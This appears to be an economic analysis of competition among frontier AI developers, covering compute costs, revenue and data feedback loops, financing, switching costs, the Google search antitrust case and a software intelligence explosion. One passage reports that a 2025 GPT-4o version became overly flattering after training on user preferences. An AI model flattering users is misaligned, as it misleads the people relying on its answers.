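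Their broader point holds up better. Anthropic's revenue covered all of its compute and left about $7.3 billion for salaries and everything else. Its operating loss over the first nine months of the year was only $1.26 billion, according to the research firm Sacra. The comparison is also a little unfair to Anthropic, because research done in the spring goes into models sold in the autumn, when its quarterly revenue had reached about $17 billion. OpenAI, by contrast, has large operating losses. At today's budgets, customers roughly pay for one of the two leading start-ups, while investors pay for much of the other. That would be a bad sign for the second company if F were fixed, but under Sutton's theory both could cut their research budgets and survive, provided that neither fell far behind by cutting first.

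Compute budgets are rising. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) puts the company's future compute commitments at $518 billion, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts them at roughly $800 billion. If a developer has to pay for capacity whether or not it uses it, some marginal costs become fixed costs. Which developers can finance such commitments is a separate question from whether the market can support them.

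### Scarce chips keep marginal cost above zero

*Up the Stack* points out that business software companies have kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades, partly because copying an ordinary program costs almost nothing. But an AI developer needs chips, memory and electricity for every answer. When these are scarce, an hour of computing used for one customer is unavailable to other customers or the research team. The marginal cost of serving that customer is the value the hour would have had in those other uses, even if the developer bought the chips long ago.

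Anthropic's rapid growth made each additional unit of capacity more expensive in the third quarter, as in the ping-pong example. Sacra reports that Anthropic's ratio of revenue to compute and infrastructure expense fell from 2.08 to 1.72. The company attributed the drop mainly to $5 billion of more expensive short-term compute, which made up about half of that expense for the quarter.

A chip shortage doesn't by itself make two developers cheaper than one. If chips are expensive because the whole industry wants them, dividing the customers between two companies won't lower the price, because both companies bid for the same limited supply. A single buyer might even get a better price. Rising costs favour a second firm only if they come from something inside the first one, such as a limit on how many data centres it can manage at once.

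Scarcity does help rivals in another way, because a leader without enough chips can't serve the whole market, however good its model is, and the customers it turns away have to buy from someone else. The leader also has little reason to start a price war for customers it couldn't serve. In 1983 the economists David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed that firms which first build capacity and then compete on price can end up with the higher Cournot prices. So capacity limits are a reason to think that the free-entry example is closer to the truth than the version in which two firms ruin each other, but only while the shortage lasts.

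### What does outspending a rival buy?

A model's performance improves as a power law of the compute used to train it, so each further improvement requires multiplying the compute by the same factor. In the version that OpenAI's researchers published in 2020, a model's prediction error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute lowers the error by about 11%. Goldstein and Salib conclude that a newcomer can offer a model nearly as good as those at the frontier for much less money.

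A rough calculation converts this into months of progress. Frontier training compute grows about 2.5 times a year in the scenario analysis above. Goldstein and Salib cite an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance halves every eight months, so each unit of compute becomes about 2.8 times as productive each year. Together, these trends make effective compute (computing power times the efficiency of the algorithms that use it) grow about sevenfold a year, or 2.8 doublings. The ECI has recently risen 14 points a year, so one doubling corresponds to about five points, or a little over four months of progress.

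On these numbers, a developer that spends twice as much on training as an equally skilled rival leads by about four months, and one that spends ten times as much leads by about 14 months. The estimate is crude because it attributes all progress to training compute and better algorithms, even though some progress comes from letting models work longer on each answer.

The calculation also shows that a constant spending ratio produces a constant lead. A company that spends twice as much as its rival every year stays four months ahead, and it has to keep raising the ratio to keep widening the gap. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, against threefold for OpenAI. Even if all of that faster growth went into training, Anthropic would gain only about two points a year on OpenAI, less than many single releases have added to the top score.

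*Who will provide AI to the world?* objects that although diminishing returns normally limit concentration, larger models trained on more data have kept improving, despite many predictions that they would stop. Both can be true, because models can improve steadily while each improvement costs several times more than the last. Applying Sutton's theory depends most on knowing how much customers will pay for a better model, which index scores don't measure. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) assumes that extra quality is worth less and less to buyers, but it also assumes a single seller, so it can't show how many sellers there would be.

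If buyers do value extra quality less and less, the field has room for several developers, though not for dozens. Even if doubling quality, as customers value it, took a thousand times the money, the equation above would allow only six or seven equal firms. Frontier developers may also be competing for only part of the AI market. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* predicts that cheap open-weight models will take routine work such as drafting and ordinary coding, leaving frontier developers to recover their costs from the minority of customers who need the best models.

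A small advantage could be worth a great deal among those customers. A company that wants an AI agent to finish a week's engineering work unattended has little use for a model that does nine-tenths of the work and then breaks something. If a model five points ahead on the index can finish the work and its rivals can't, its developer can win the whole contract.

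## Does revenue buy a lead that earns more revenue?

A developer that wins such contracts can spend the money on its next model. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, presented this as the company's strategy in *The Work Now Within Reach* (2026). Friar argued that better models bring wider use, and that the revenue pays for more research and infrastructure. This kind of feedback loop, in which a better product brings in the resources to improve it further, is often called a flywheel. At the time, OpenAI had more than a billion weekly users and 2.5 million business customers.

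A better model attracts customers or persuades existing ones to spend more. Revenue rises, and investors who expect it to keep rising put in more money. The developer uses the revenue and investment to buy chips and hire researchers, who build a better model. But developers in second and third place go through the same cycle, so a leader pulls away only if its lead grows with each round.

### How strong does the loop have to be?

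Suppose that a developer whose model is 1% more capable than its rival's earns r% more revenue. A developer with 1% more revenue spends c% more on compute, and one that spends 1% more on compute gets a model that is k% more capable. The strength of the loop is the product of the three responses:

g = r × c × k.

Here are two cases with invented numbers, both starting from a 10% lead in capability.

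| | r | c | k | g | Lead after one round | Lead after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead fades | 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.48 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| Lead grows | 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.12 | 11.2% | 14.0% |

In both cases the leader earns 20% more revenue and spends 16% more on compute. The cases differ only in how much capability the extra compute adds. If a round takes a year, the value of a − s in the simple model of the gap is about −0.7 in the first case and about +0.1 in the second.

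A loop with g below 1 still magnifies a lasting advantage, such as a better research team, though it can't turn one lucky release into a permanent lead. If the team's skill adds 10 percentage points to the lead in every round, the lead settles at 10/(1 − g)%, or about 19% when g is 0.48.

### What do the accounts suggest?

Anthropic's accounts give a rough value for c. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that quarterly revenue grew 1,368% in the year to June 2026, while compute and infrastructure expenses grew 300%. Revenue was therefore 14.7 times its level a year earlier and compute spending was four times its level, which makes c about 0.5. If we include the next quarter, when compute was more expensive, c is about 0.64.

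For k we can use the last section's estimate that doubling training spending buys about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The unit cancels out because r and k both use it. With c at 0.64, a developer has to triple its revenue to double its compute spending. So g reaches 1 only if a five-point lead gives a developer about three times the revenue of an otherwise equal rival.

OpenAI led the index from December 2025 to June 2026, at one point by 5.8 points, but lost first place in revenue during those months.

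| Revenue, $ billion | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, whole year | 4.6 | 13.1 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 4.7 | about 5.7 |
| Second quarter | 11.6 | about 6.8 |
| Third quarter | 17.0 | 10 |

Anthropic's figures come from its stock market filing. OpenAI is private, and its quarterly figures come from press reports. *Anthropic's S-1*, by Augment, gives the first-quarter figure. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, in The Straits Times (2026), gives the third-quarter figure, and the growth rate in its headline implies the second-quarter figure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought in December 2025 that the company could overtake OpenAI in revenue, according to Fortune (2026). It did so within about six months.

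The index is a poor guide to what customers pay for. Much of Anthropic's business comes from companies, and its models were especially good at programming. Revenue responds to new models, sometimes within weeks. The data vendor TickerTrends (2026), in *TickerTrends Tracked a Slowdown in OpenAI's ARR Growth*, estimates that OpenAI's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose 13.4% in the four weeks around the release of GPT-6 Astra, but only 1.9% in the almost eight weeks that followed. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, partly attributes the slowdown to customers' dislike of GPT-6.2, even though it matched Anthropic's best model on the index.

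Anthropic has had a similar experience. Its quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47% in the third quarter, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Mowshowitz attributes this largely to a period when the practical quality of its models slipped relative to rivals'. Price cuts and discounts also reduced its revenue growth between the two quarters by about $600 million. Anthropic's run rate has since risen, but the company warned in its filing that growth may slow, according to Ehsan (2026) in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*.

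So r is clearly above zero, but nobody can yet put a reliable number on it. The large revenue gap between Anthropic and OpenAI hasn't grown since Anthropic took the lead, which is some evidence against a strong loop. Anthropic earned about 1.7 times as much as OpenAI in both the second and third quarters, and its run rate was about 1.6 times OpenAI's at the end of November. Three readings over eight months can't rule out a slowly growing gap, and the two companies may calculate their run rates differently.

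Google's AI business is harder to compare. The nearest published figure is Google Cloud's revenue, which rose 103% to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). That figure includes ordinary cloud services and computing Google rents to other AI developers, but leaves out whatever Gemini adds to Google's search business.

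### Money is easier to get than chips

Revenue can change within weeks, but adding chips and data centres takes much longer. In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly that much borrowing for the project. Lenders are releasing the money for chips in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, with about $24 billion due to be released by summer 2027. Since early 2024 no developer has kept first place on the capabilities index for more than about seven months, so a lead can end before the chips it paid for are running.

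Developers get round the delay by borrowing against future revenue. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the plan, and much of the borrowing came before its sales rose sharply. Followers can also raise money this way if they can convince lenders that they will succeed later.

Anthropic has also had more money than it could quickly turn into computing power. By the end of June 2026 it had raised $141 billion and still held $132 billion. Yet it needed expensive short-term compute in the third quarter, which turned an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. When chips and power are this scarce, some of a leader's extra money pushes up prices instead of buying more computing power. A dollar of spending then buys less capability, and k falls.

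Most AI compute also belongs to companies that make their money from other businesses. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide at the end of 2025. OpenAI was using about 11% of them, Google DeepMind 10%, Anthropic 7%, Meta 6% and SpaceXAI 4%. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google alone holds about a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022, and three quarters of Google's share is on chips it designed itself. Google DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's total.

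The large technology companies are adding to this stock faster than any AI developer could pay for from its own sales. The OECD cites a forecast that the five largest American technology companies will raise their capital spending (money for lasting assets such as data centres) from $400 billion in 2025 to $660 billion in 2026. By October the forecast looked too low. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) put Amazon's plans for the year at about $220 billion, Alphabet's at up to $205 billion, Microsoft's at about $170 billion and Meta's at up to $145 billion. Together, these four budgets are more than five times the combined run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI. Who gets the next data centre therefore depends at least as much on the plans of a few cloud companies as on which developer sold most last quarter.

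### The leader's money also reaches its rivals

Google and Amazon own stakes in Anthropic, rent computing to it and resell its models. Google also competes with it. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $269 billion for future compute, so if its sales grow as planned, part of the proceeds will help pay for Google's Gemini. Anthropic also rents computing from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month under a contract that runs until May 2029, according to inter.capital. Anthropic, the developer with the highest revenue, could therefore pay up to $45 billion to a developer with a much weaker model, although either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice.

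Lenders and chip makers back several developers too. Broadcom, a chip company, backs $30 billion of the $34.5 billion in debt for Anthropic's Google-designed chips, promising to cover part of the losses if Anthropic stops paying. Google gives similar support to the data centres, which may also give it influence over Anthropic. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone want to repeat the arrangement for more than 20 gigawatts of computing by 2028, for customers that include Anthropic and OpenAI. The suppliers have good reason to back more than one developer, because a chip maker with only one large customer would have little bargaining power, and two developers bidding against each other will probably buy more chips than one.

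OpenAI trails Anthropic by much less in future compute than in revenue. In late November Parekh put Anthropic's compute commitments at about $895 billion and OpenAI's at $750 billion. Anthropic's commitments were thus about a fifth larger, while its revenue run rate was about three fifths higher. The totals may not cover the same things or the same years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected compute payments outside Anthropic's figure. Still, OpenAI has evidently not had to scale back its plans in proportion to its revenue.

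A parent company can keep a trailing developer going for even longer. Google's parent, Alphabet, had an operating income of $40.6 billion in the third quarter, more than twice Anthropic's revenue. Most of Alphabet's revenue comes from search and its other consumer services, so Google can keep training frontier models while Gemini is in third place. It has a strong reason to do so for as long as its managers think AI is essential to search. In the formula, c is close to zero for Google because its spending on compute hardly depends on what its models earn. But even Alphabet's money is limited. It spent a record $51.4 billion on capital projects that quarter and had a free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion, according to Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, which means its operations didn't bring in enough cash to cover its investment.

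### What happens when investors pull back?

Outside money keeps weaker developers in the race, so a shortage could force them out. Suppose a developer buys $10 billion of compute with revenue and another $10 billion with money that investors provide regardless of sales. A 1% rise in revenue then raises the compute budget by 0.5%, so c is 0.5. If investors cut their contribution to $2.5 billion, c rises to 0.8. With r at 2 and k at 0.7, g rises from 0.7 to 1.12, so a lead that would have faded now grows, even though every developer can afford less compute.

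In practice, investors do look at sales. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reports that Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, passing OpenAI's valuation for the first time. Anthropic also passed OpenAI in revenue that quarter. When investment follows revenue, c is higher in good times too, so a downturn changes it less than in the example.

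The autumn of 2026 was a partial test. An index of chip companies' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). On 19 November, during this decline, Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each, raising $81 billion, the most in any initial public offering. That would pay for about two years of compute at the company's third-quarter rate of spending, but Anthropic may not have received all of it, because its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also allowed existing shareholders to sell shares and keep the proceeds. The share price fell below $83 within days, but by 4 December it was 45% above the offering price.

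OpenAI, meanwhile, couldn't fill its $20 billion private round even after reducing the amount and its target valuation. The comparison with Anthropic slightly overstates Anthropic's advantage, because a public offering reaches many more buyers than a private round, and OpenAI has postponed its own offering until 2027. But most of the money went to the company with higher revenue and much smaller losses, and a fall in financing would leave fewer leading developers by directing money in this way.

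OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year and has $130 billion on its balance sheet, according to a source who spoke to Forlini. If most of that $130 billion is cash, the company could keep using it at this rate for nearly three years without raising more. Its compute commitments could shorten that time. Bad news about one developer can also make financing harder for others. When reports of OpenAI's flat revenue appeared on 4 December, CoreWeave's shares fell 12%. Nvidia's fell 8%, though its chief executive's Senate appearance the day before also contributed.

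Epoch AI concluded in August, before the sell-off, that financing was unlikely to limit the growth of compute in the near term. That conclusion rested partly on guarantees from Broadcom and Google. Lenders charged Anthropic 5.75% on most of the chip debt that Broadcom backed and 8.5% on the chip debt it didn't back. A credit shortage would first affect developers without such a backer.

OpenAI looks the most financially exposed of the five large American developers, because it has large losses and no parent company to cover them. If it ran out of money, and neither a buyer nor the government stepped in, Google, Meta and SpaceX would still have other businesses to pay for their models, and Anthropic would still have its customers and its cash. A financing crisis could easily reduce the number of frontier developers, but given these finances, it would more likely leave three or four than one.

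## Do users and their data make the leader's models better?

Each conversation gives a developer a record of what the user asked for and often some sign of whether the answer helped. If those records make the next model better, more people will use it and generate more records. The leader could then extend its lead even over rivals that can raise as much money. INET's *Neural Network Effects*, an essay on research by Korinek and Vipra, lists this loop among the forces that could tip the market, along with users' reluctance to leave a system they are used to.

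*Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of learning from customers. In across-user learning, one customer's data improve the product for everyone, as when data from each Google Maps driver improve its traffic predictions. In within-user learning, the data help only the person they came from, as when a Nest thermostat learns one household's habits. A chatbot can learn in both ways. Its developer may notice that it often gets tax questions wrong and fix that for all users, while its memory that one user is a vegetarian helps only that user.

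Within-user learning makes existing customers hard for rivals to win away, but it doesn't help a company compete for new ones. Combined with learning across users, it gives a company a stronger advantage than either kind alone. A user who expects a product's memory to tie them to it has a reason to choose the product that most other people will choose, because those people's use will keep improving it.

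### When does extra data protect a leader?

In Hagiu and Wright's model, an incumbent (I) and an entrant (E) compete on price. A product is worth s to customers without any customer data, and learning from customers can add at most f. Once both firms have learned all they can, the entrant wins if

s_E + f_E ≥ s_I + f_I.

In an economic model of firms that learn from customer data, a firm that still has a lot to learn will sell below cost to attract customers, because each one is worth more to it than to a firm with less left to learn. An entrant with less data but a better algorithm can therefore win. The model can't show whether data lead to monopoly, because its customers are all alike and, by assumption, one firm serves all of them in every period.

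How much usage data protect the leader depends on how quickly the benefit of more data shrinks. Suppose a product is worth 100 without usage data and data can add up to 20. After D recorded uses, it is worth 100 + 20 × D/(D + h), where h is the number of uses that gives half of the possible benefit. Suppose also that the leader has 100 million recorded uses and the follower has 10 million.

| Uses needed for half the benefit (h) | Leader's product | Follower's product | Gap |
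|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 119.8 | 118.2 | 1.6 |
| 100 million | 110.0 | 101.8 | 8.2 |
| 10 billion | 100.2 | 100.0 | 0.2 |

The follower has already learned nearly everything when h is 1 million, and even the leader has learned almost nothing when h is 10 billion, so data give the leader much protection only in the middle case. Even then, a newcomer whose product was worth 110 without data would beat the leader by 111.8 to 110.0. Data also go out of date. If records become useless after a year, a rival that wins over the leader's customers will have more useful data than the leader a year later.

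The data loop adds to the revenue loop. In the earlier example of a lead that fades, the revenue loop had a strength of 0.48, so data would have to add 0.52 to bring the total to 1, the point at which leads begin to grow. If a 1% better model attracts 2% more use, 1% more use would have to make the model at least 0.26% better to add that much. In the example above, 1% more data never raises the product's value by more than about 0.05%, which would bring the total strength to only 0.57.

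Rivals may also be able to copy an improvement or find similar data elsewhere. Hagiu and Wright, in *Is knowledge power?*, give the example of speech recognition. Users once had to train Nuance's Dragon software to understand their own voices, which tied them to it. Researchers then used existing databases to train systems that could understand almost anyone, and many companies entered the market. Oxera's *Data enabled learning policy implications* (2021) concludes that the value of learning from customers has largely disappeared in speech recognition.

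More data may keep improving how models handle rare cases. A driver-assistance system may reach 90% accuracy with a moderate amount of data and need far more to reach 99.99%, but people can't trust it with their lives without that higher accuracy. The same could be true of AI agents that work unattended for days, since one unusual mistake can ruin the whole job.

### What happened in web search

Google's search engine is the best-documented case of a data loop. In 2024 the US District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, using exclusive contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. According to the court's 2025 ruling on remedies, *United States v. Google LLC*, Google records which results people click, how long they hover over a link and how soon they return to the results. It uses these records to decide which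 pages to collect, how often to revisit them and how to rank them.

User data matters most for rare, local and very recent queries. One of Google's ranking systems learns from 13 months of user data, an amount that Microsoft's Bing would need more than 17 years to collect. Bing handles unusual queries poorly partly because it receives so few of them. Users who get poor answers leave, and Bing then receives even fewer. Schaefer and colleagues (2018), cited by Hagiu and Wright, also found that search results improve with more data on earlier searches.

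Search is weaker evidence that data alone can tip a market, because half of all queries reached Google through contracts that the US District Court for the District of Columbia found illegal. The court didn't calculate how much of Google's scale came from those contracts, and ruled that it didn't have to. The contracts also brought in advertising revenue, which helped Google pay for the next round of default deals. Its advertising revenue rose from nearly $47 billion in 2014 to more than $146 billion in 2021, and it spent billions of dollars a year on those deals.

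Better algorithms later replaced much of the data. Google trained a newer ranking model, RankEmbed, on a hundredth of the data used for its earlier models and got better results, especially on rare queries, where having more data had helped most. The court still ordered Google to share the click and query data behind RankEmbed with qualified competitors, because the model had added to Google's lead in quality. Competitors may gain little from this, since Google's privacy filters removed 99% of queries when it shared search data under European rules. Hagiu and Wright also warn that companies that expect to have to share data may compete less hard for customers.

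The court reached a different conclusion about AI models. Google doesn't use click and query data to pre-train Gemini, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, because it considered this and decided the benefits didn't justify it. Google does use some search data in later training for the AI answers in its search results, but the plaintiffs didn't show how much, or that it made those answers better than rivals'. The court therefore didn't order Google to share Gemini's training data. The legal scholar Hovenkamp points out that data from one product can often improve a company's other AI products. Google was an ideal candidate to benefit in this way, but the trial produced little evidence that it had.

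### Has reinforcement learning made user data unimportant?

Goldstein and Salib argue that user data are now, "to a first approximation, irrelevant" to progress in AI. They point to the rise of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to the right answers. Engineers build virtual environments with difficult tasks and automatic checks on the results, and a developer with few customers can build these too. Too much training on what users like can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when a version of GPT-4o became too flattering.

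The early history of chatbots fits this argument. OpenAI finished the base training of GPT-4, the model with the longest lead on record, in August 2022, three months before it launched ChatGPT. Feedback from ChatGPT's users helped only with the refinements OpenAI made between that launch and GPT-4's release in March 2023. OpenAI then gained far more users than anyone else. It estimated its share of the American chatbot market at about 85% in December 2024, with Gemini at 7% and Claude at 3%. Google estimated that ChatGPT received 1.2 billion queries a day in March 2025 and the Gemini app 140 million. But Google took first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index that month, by two points, and Anthropic has since led it too.

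User data may still have helped OpenAI. ChatGPT had about 8.6 times as many queries as Gemini, or roughly three doublings. If each doubling added one point on the index, OpenAI's users would have given it a three-point advantage, and Google would have needed five points from elsewhere to lead by two. Google's researchers and chips could have made up that difference. But if the data loop were strong enough to outweigh every other advantage, OpenAI should have stayed in front.

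Coding products are a harder case for Goldstein and Salib because user data from these products resembles built environments. A training task needs a starting point, a goal and a way to check the result. A programmer's session with an AI agent supplies the first two and often the third, since the result can be judged by whether the program passes its tests and whether the programmer keeps the agent's changes. Cursor, which makes a code editor, reported in September 2025 that it was updating its autocomplete model throughout the day using customers' reactions to its suggestions. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

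Cursor's example is evidence that usage can quickly improve a narrow product. It also shows that usage records don't always go to the leading model developer. Cursor sits between programmers and the companies whose models it offers, and can use what it learns to build its own models. Developers can also get coding tasks from public software projects, which often include bug descriptions and tests for the fixes.

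Developers seem to see some value in their customers' data. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking people on its consumer plans to let it train on their chats and coding sessions, and said it would keep the data for up to five years if they agreed. It is unlikely to have risked annoying privacy-minded customers for data it considered useless. The change did not apply to business customers. OpenAI similarly trained on consumers' conversations unless they opted out, but not on business customers' data by default. Much of the most useful material, such as records of agents doing long professional tasks, comes from businesses. Anthropic's rapid growth among companies has therefore probably added much more to its revenue than to its training data.

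Goldstein and Salib concede that user data could become important again as reinforcement learning spreads to work that engineers can't easily simulate. They imagine a model learning an electrician's job by watching through a camera and telling a person what to do. The developer might have to pay that person, in which case any developer with enough money could get the data, however few customers it had. The Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* argues that newcomers can already buy the data they need or get it for free. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data Layered Power*, is less reassured, arguing that companies increasingly gain power by controlling who can produce and use future data, and less by holding a large existing stock. If agents' work records turn out to be the scarce input, the companies whose software the agents work in will have a strong position, whether or not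 they have the best model.

### What keeps customers with one developer?

A developer can keep its customers without learning anything that improves its models. The cost of leaving may be small for an ordinary user. Suppose an assistant's stored memory is worth $10 a month to someone, and a new assistant would take three months to learn as much at a steady rate. Switching then costs about $15 in lost convenience, less than many people pay for a month's subscription. If the learning took two years, the cost would be about $120. The user can reduce this cost by having the old assistant write out its stored memory and giving the text to the new one.

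In Hagiu and Wright's model, the winning firm also earns less from within-user learning, such as memory, than from across-user learning. Customers who try the rival help it learn about them and can get a better deal later, so the winner has to keep its price lower.

Many products already combine several developers' models. Microsoft uses OpenAI's models and others in its Copilot assistant, and DuckDuckGo's chat service lets people choose between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Routing services such as OpenRouter let a software company change models with little more than a new line of code. Yet most business customers in Microsoft's data relied almost entirely on one model. To switch models, a company that uses agents has to test the new one on its own work, rewrite instructions and repeat its security checks. Open standards remove some of this work. In 2024, Anthropic published one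 for connecting models to other software, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the following year.

Switching costs protect a leader less while the market is growing quickly. Anthropic passed OpenAI in revenue in 2026 even though OpenAI's revenue kept rising, so Anthropic can't have relied mainly on taking OpenAI's existing business. Once most companies have chosen a supplier, a challenger will have to persuade them to leave, and switching costs will matter more.

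Default placement can bring an assistant users who never chose it. Apple began building ChatGPT into its devices in December 2024, and Google has deals to promote Gemini with Samsung, Motorola and Lenovo. Meta put its assistant into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and by March 2025 the assistant was receiving over 200 million queries a day, more than the Gemini app. Yet Meta has never led the capabilities index, so a popular app can evidently bring an assistant many users without making its model the best.

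The 2025 remedies ruling limits how far Google can repeat its search strategy with Gemini. For six years, Google may not sign exclusive deals for the Gemini app or require phone makers to promote it in exchange for Google's app store, though it may still pay for placement. Both sides have appealed. The government wants to stop Google sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026), while Google wants the court to overturn the monopoly verdict (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). They jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). If Google wins, the limits on its Gemini deals will probably be overturned too.

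## How could automated AI research turn a small lead into a large one?

A developer whose AI systems did its research could improve them without first turning revenue into data centres, which takes months or years, or winning users to learn from. Each improvement to the software would make the systems better at research without new chips, and they could start on the next improvement straight away. The mathematician I. J. Good described such a loop in 1965 and called it an intelligence explosion.

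Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, examines a version of this loop in which AI can do all the work of improving AI software, including training methods, model designs and data, while the amount of hardware stays fixed. The chips that train a frontier model can afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and Davidson and Eth expect that number to reach many millions within a few years. The first AI researchers might be slow. If an AI needs thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand experts. But later improvements would reduce the computing power each copy needs. Davidson and Eth guess that the time software takes to double in efficiency could fall from about six months to one or two. Whether it would then keep falling depends on a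 number they call r.

### What r measures

r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Efficiency means the amount of research work that AI can do with a given amount of computing. If A is efficiency and R is all the research effort so far, then

A ∝ R^r.

If r is 2, doubling the research, R, makes the software four times as efficient. If r is 0.5, doubling the software's efficiency takes four times the research.

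To double A, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. When AI does the research on fixed hardware, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the amount of work the AI can do in a month. Dividing the extra work by the extra workers shows how the time changes. Each doubling takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. This factor is below 1 when r is above 1, and progress speeds up. When r is below 1, progress slows down. When r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time.

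| r | Length of the first five doublings, if the first takes a month (days) |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 |
| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 |

Even if r is 0.7, software becomes about 30 times as efficient in ten months, so a feedback loop that is slowing down can still bring major changes within a year. If r is 3, the doubling times never total more than about 81 days, no matter how many doublings there are, and the formula gives infinite efficiency on day 82. In reality, r would have to fall as software approached its physical limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

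Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* reaches the same threshold from a standard equation in growth economics:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ.

The left side is the growth rate of efficiency, and E is current research effort. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, λ measures how much adding researchers in parallel speeds up progress, and θ is a constant. In this version, r is λ/β. If AI does all the research on an amount of compute c, then E = cA and the growth rate becomes θ × c^λ × A^(λ − β). This rate rises with A only if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is greater than 1.

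### How large is r?

The definition of r also applies to human researchers, so r can be estimated before AI research is automated. Epoch AI compared the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort in several fields.

| Field | Epoch AI's central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Stockfish, a chess program | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) |
| Linear programming, a method of finding the best plan under constraints | 1.1 |
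| Computer vision | 1.4 (90% range 0.8–2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles known as SAT problems | 3.5 |

For comparison, Epoch AI gets about 0.25 for the American economy as a whole, so research on software appears to pay off unusually well.

The chess figure rests on the best data. Stockfish's developers estimate how much each update improves its play, and Epoch AI converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have produced them. It measured effort by the number of tests the project ran. For the other four fields, it had only an average rate of progress and a count of researchers who published papers. None of the five estimates is statistically distinguishable from 1. Some also measure the wrong thing. The vision estimate, for example, concerns how much computing it takes to train a system, while the loop depends on how much work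 a trained system can do.

Davidson and Eth start from estimates like these and adjust them twice. They raise r to between 1 and 4, because software also gains new abilities and because different kinds of improvement multiply one another. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had growing computing power and researchers on fixed hardware would not. Both adjustments are judgements, and either could be wrong by enough to move r across the threshold of 1. Newer estimates for vision, reinforcement learning and language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also fall on both sides of 1.

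A later paper by Davidson estimates the size of the explosion. Its summary, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, gives about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would. A critic commenting on the paper pointed out that half of the inputs to one important estimate were guesses by five employees of AI companies. The percentages are best read as the opinion of people who have thought hard about the question.

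### Three months ahead

Suppose two developers follow the same path, but one started three months earlier. If effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, the leader has G^(3/12) times as much as the other developer, which is the fourth root of G.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Leader's advantage | The same advantage in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8 times | 0.8 |
| 100-fold | 3.2 times | 1.7 |
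| 10,000-fold | 10 times | 3.3 |

The follower reaches each level three months after the leader in every row, but developers make more progress in three months in the later rows. If each doubling adds about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, as estimated earlier, the leader is ahead by about 4 points in the first row and about 17 in the last. The largest lead since 2023, OpenAI's with GPT-4, was 16.5 points. So a lead that now looks like an ordinary gap between releases could become as large as any since 2023, even if the follower makes no mistakes.

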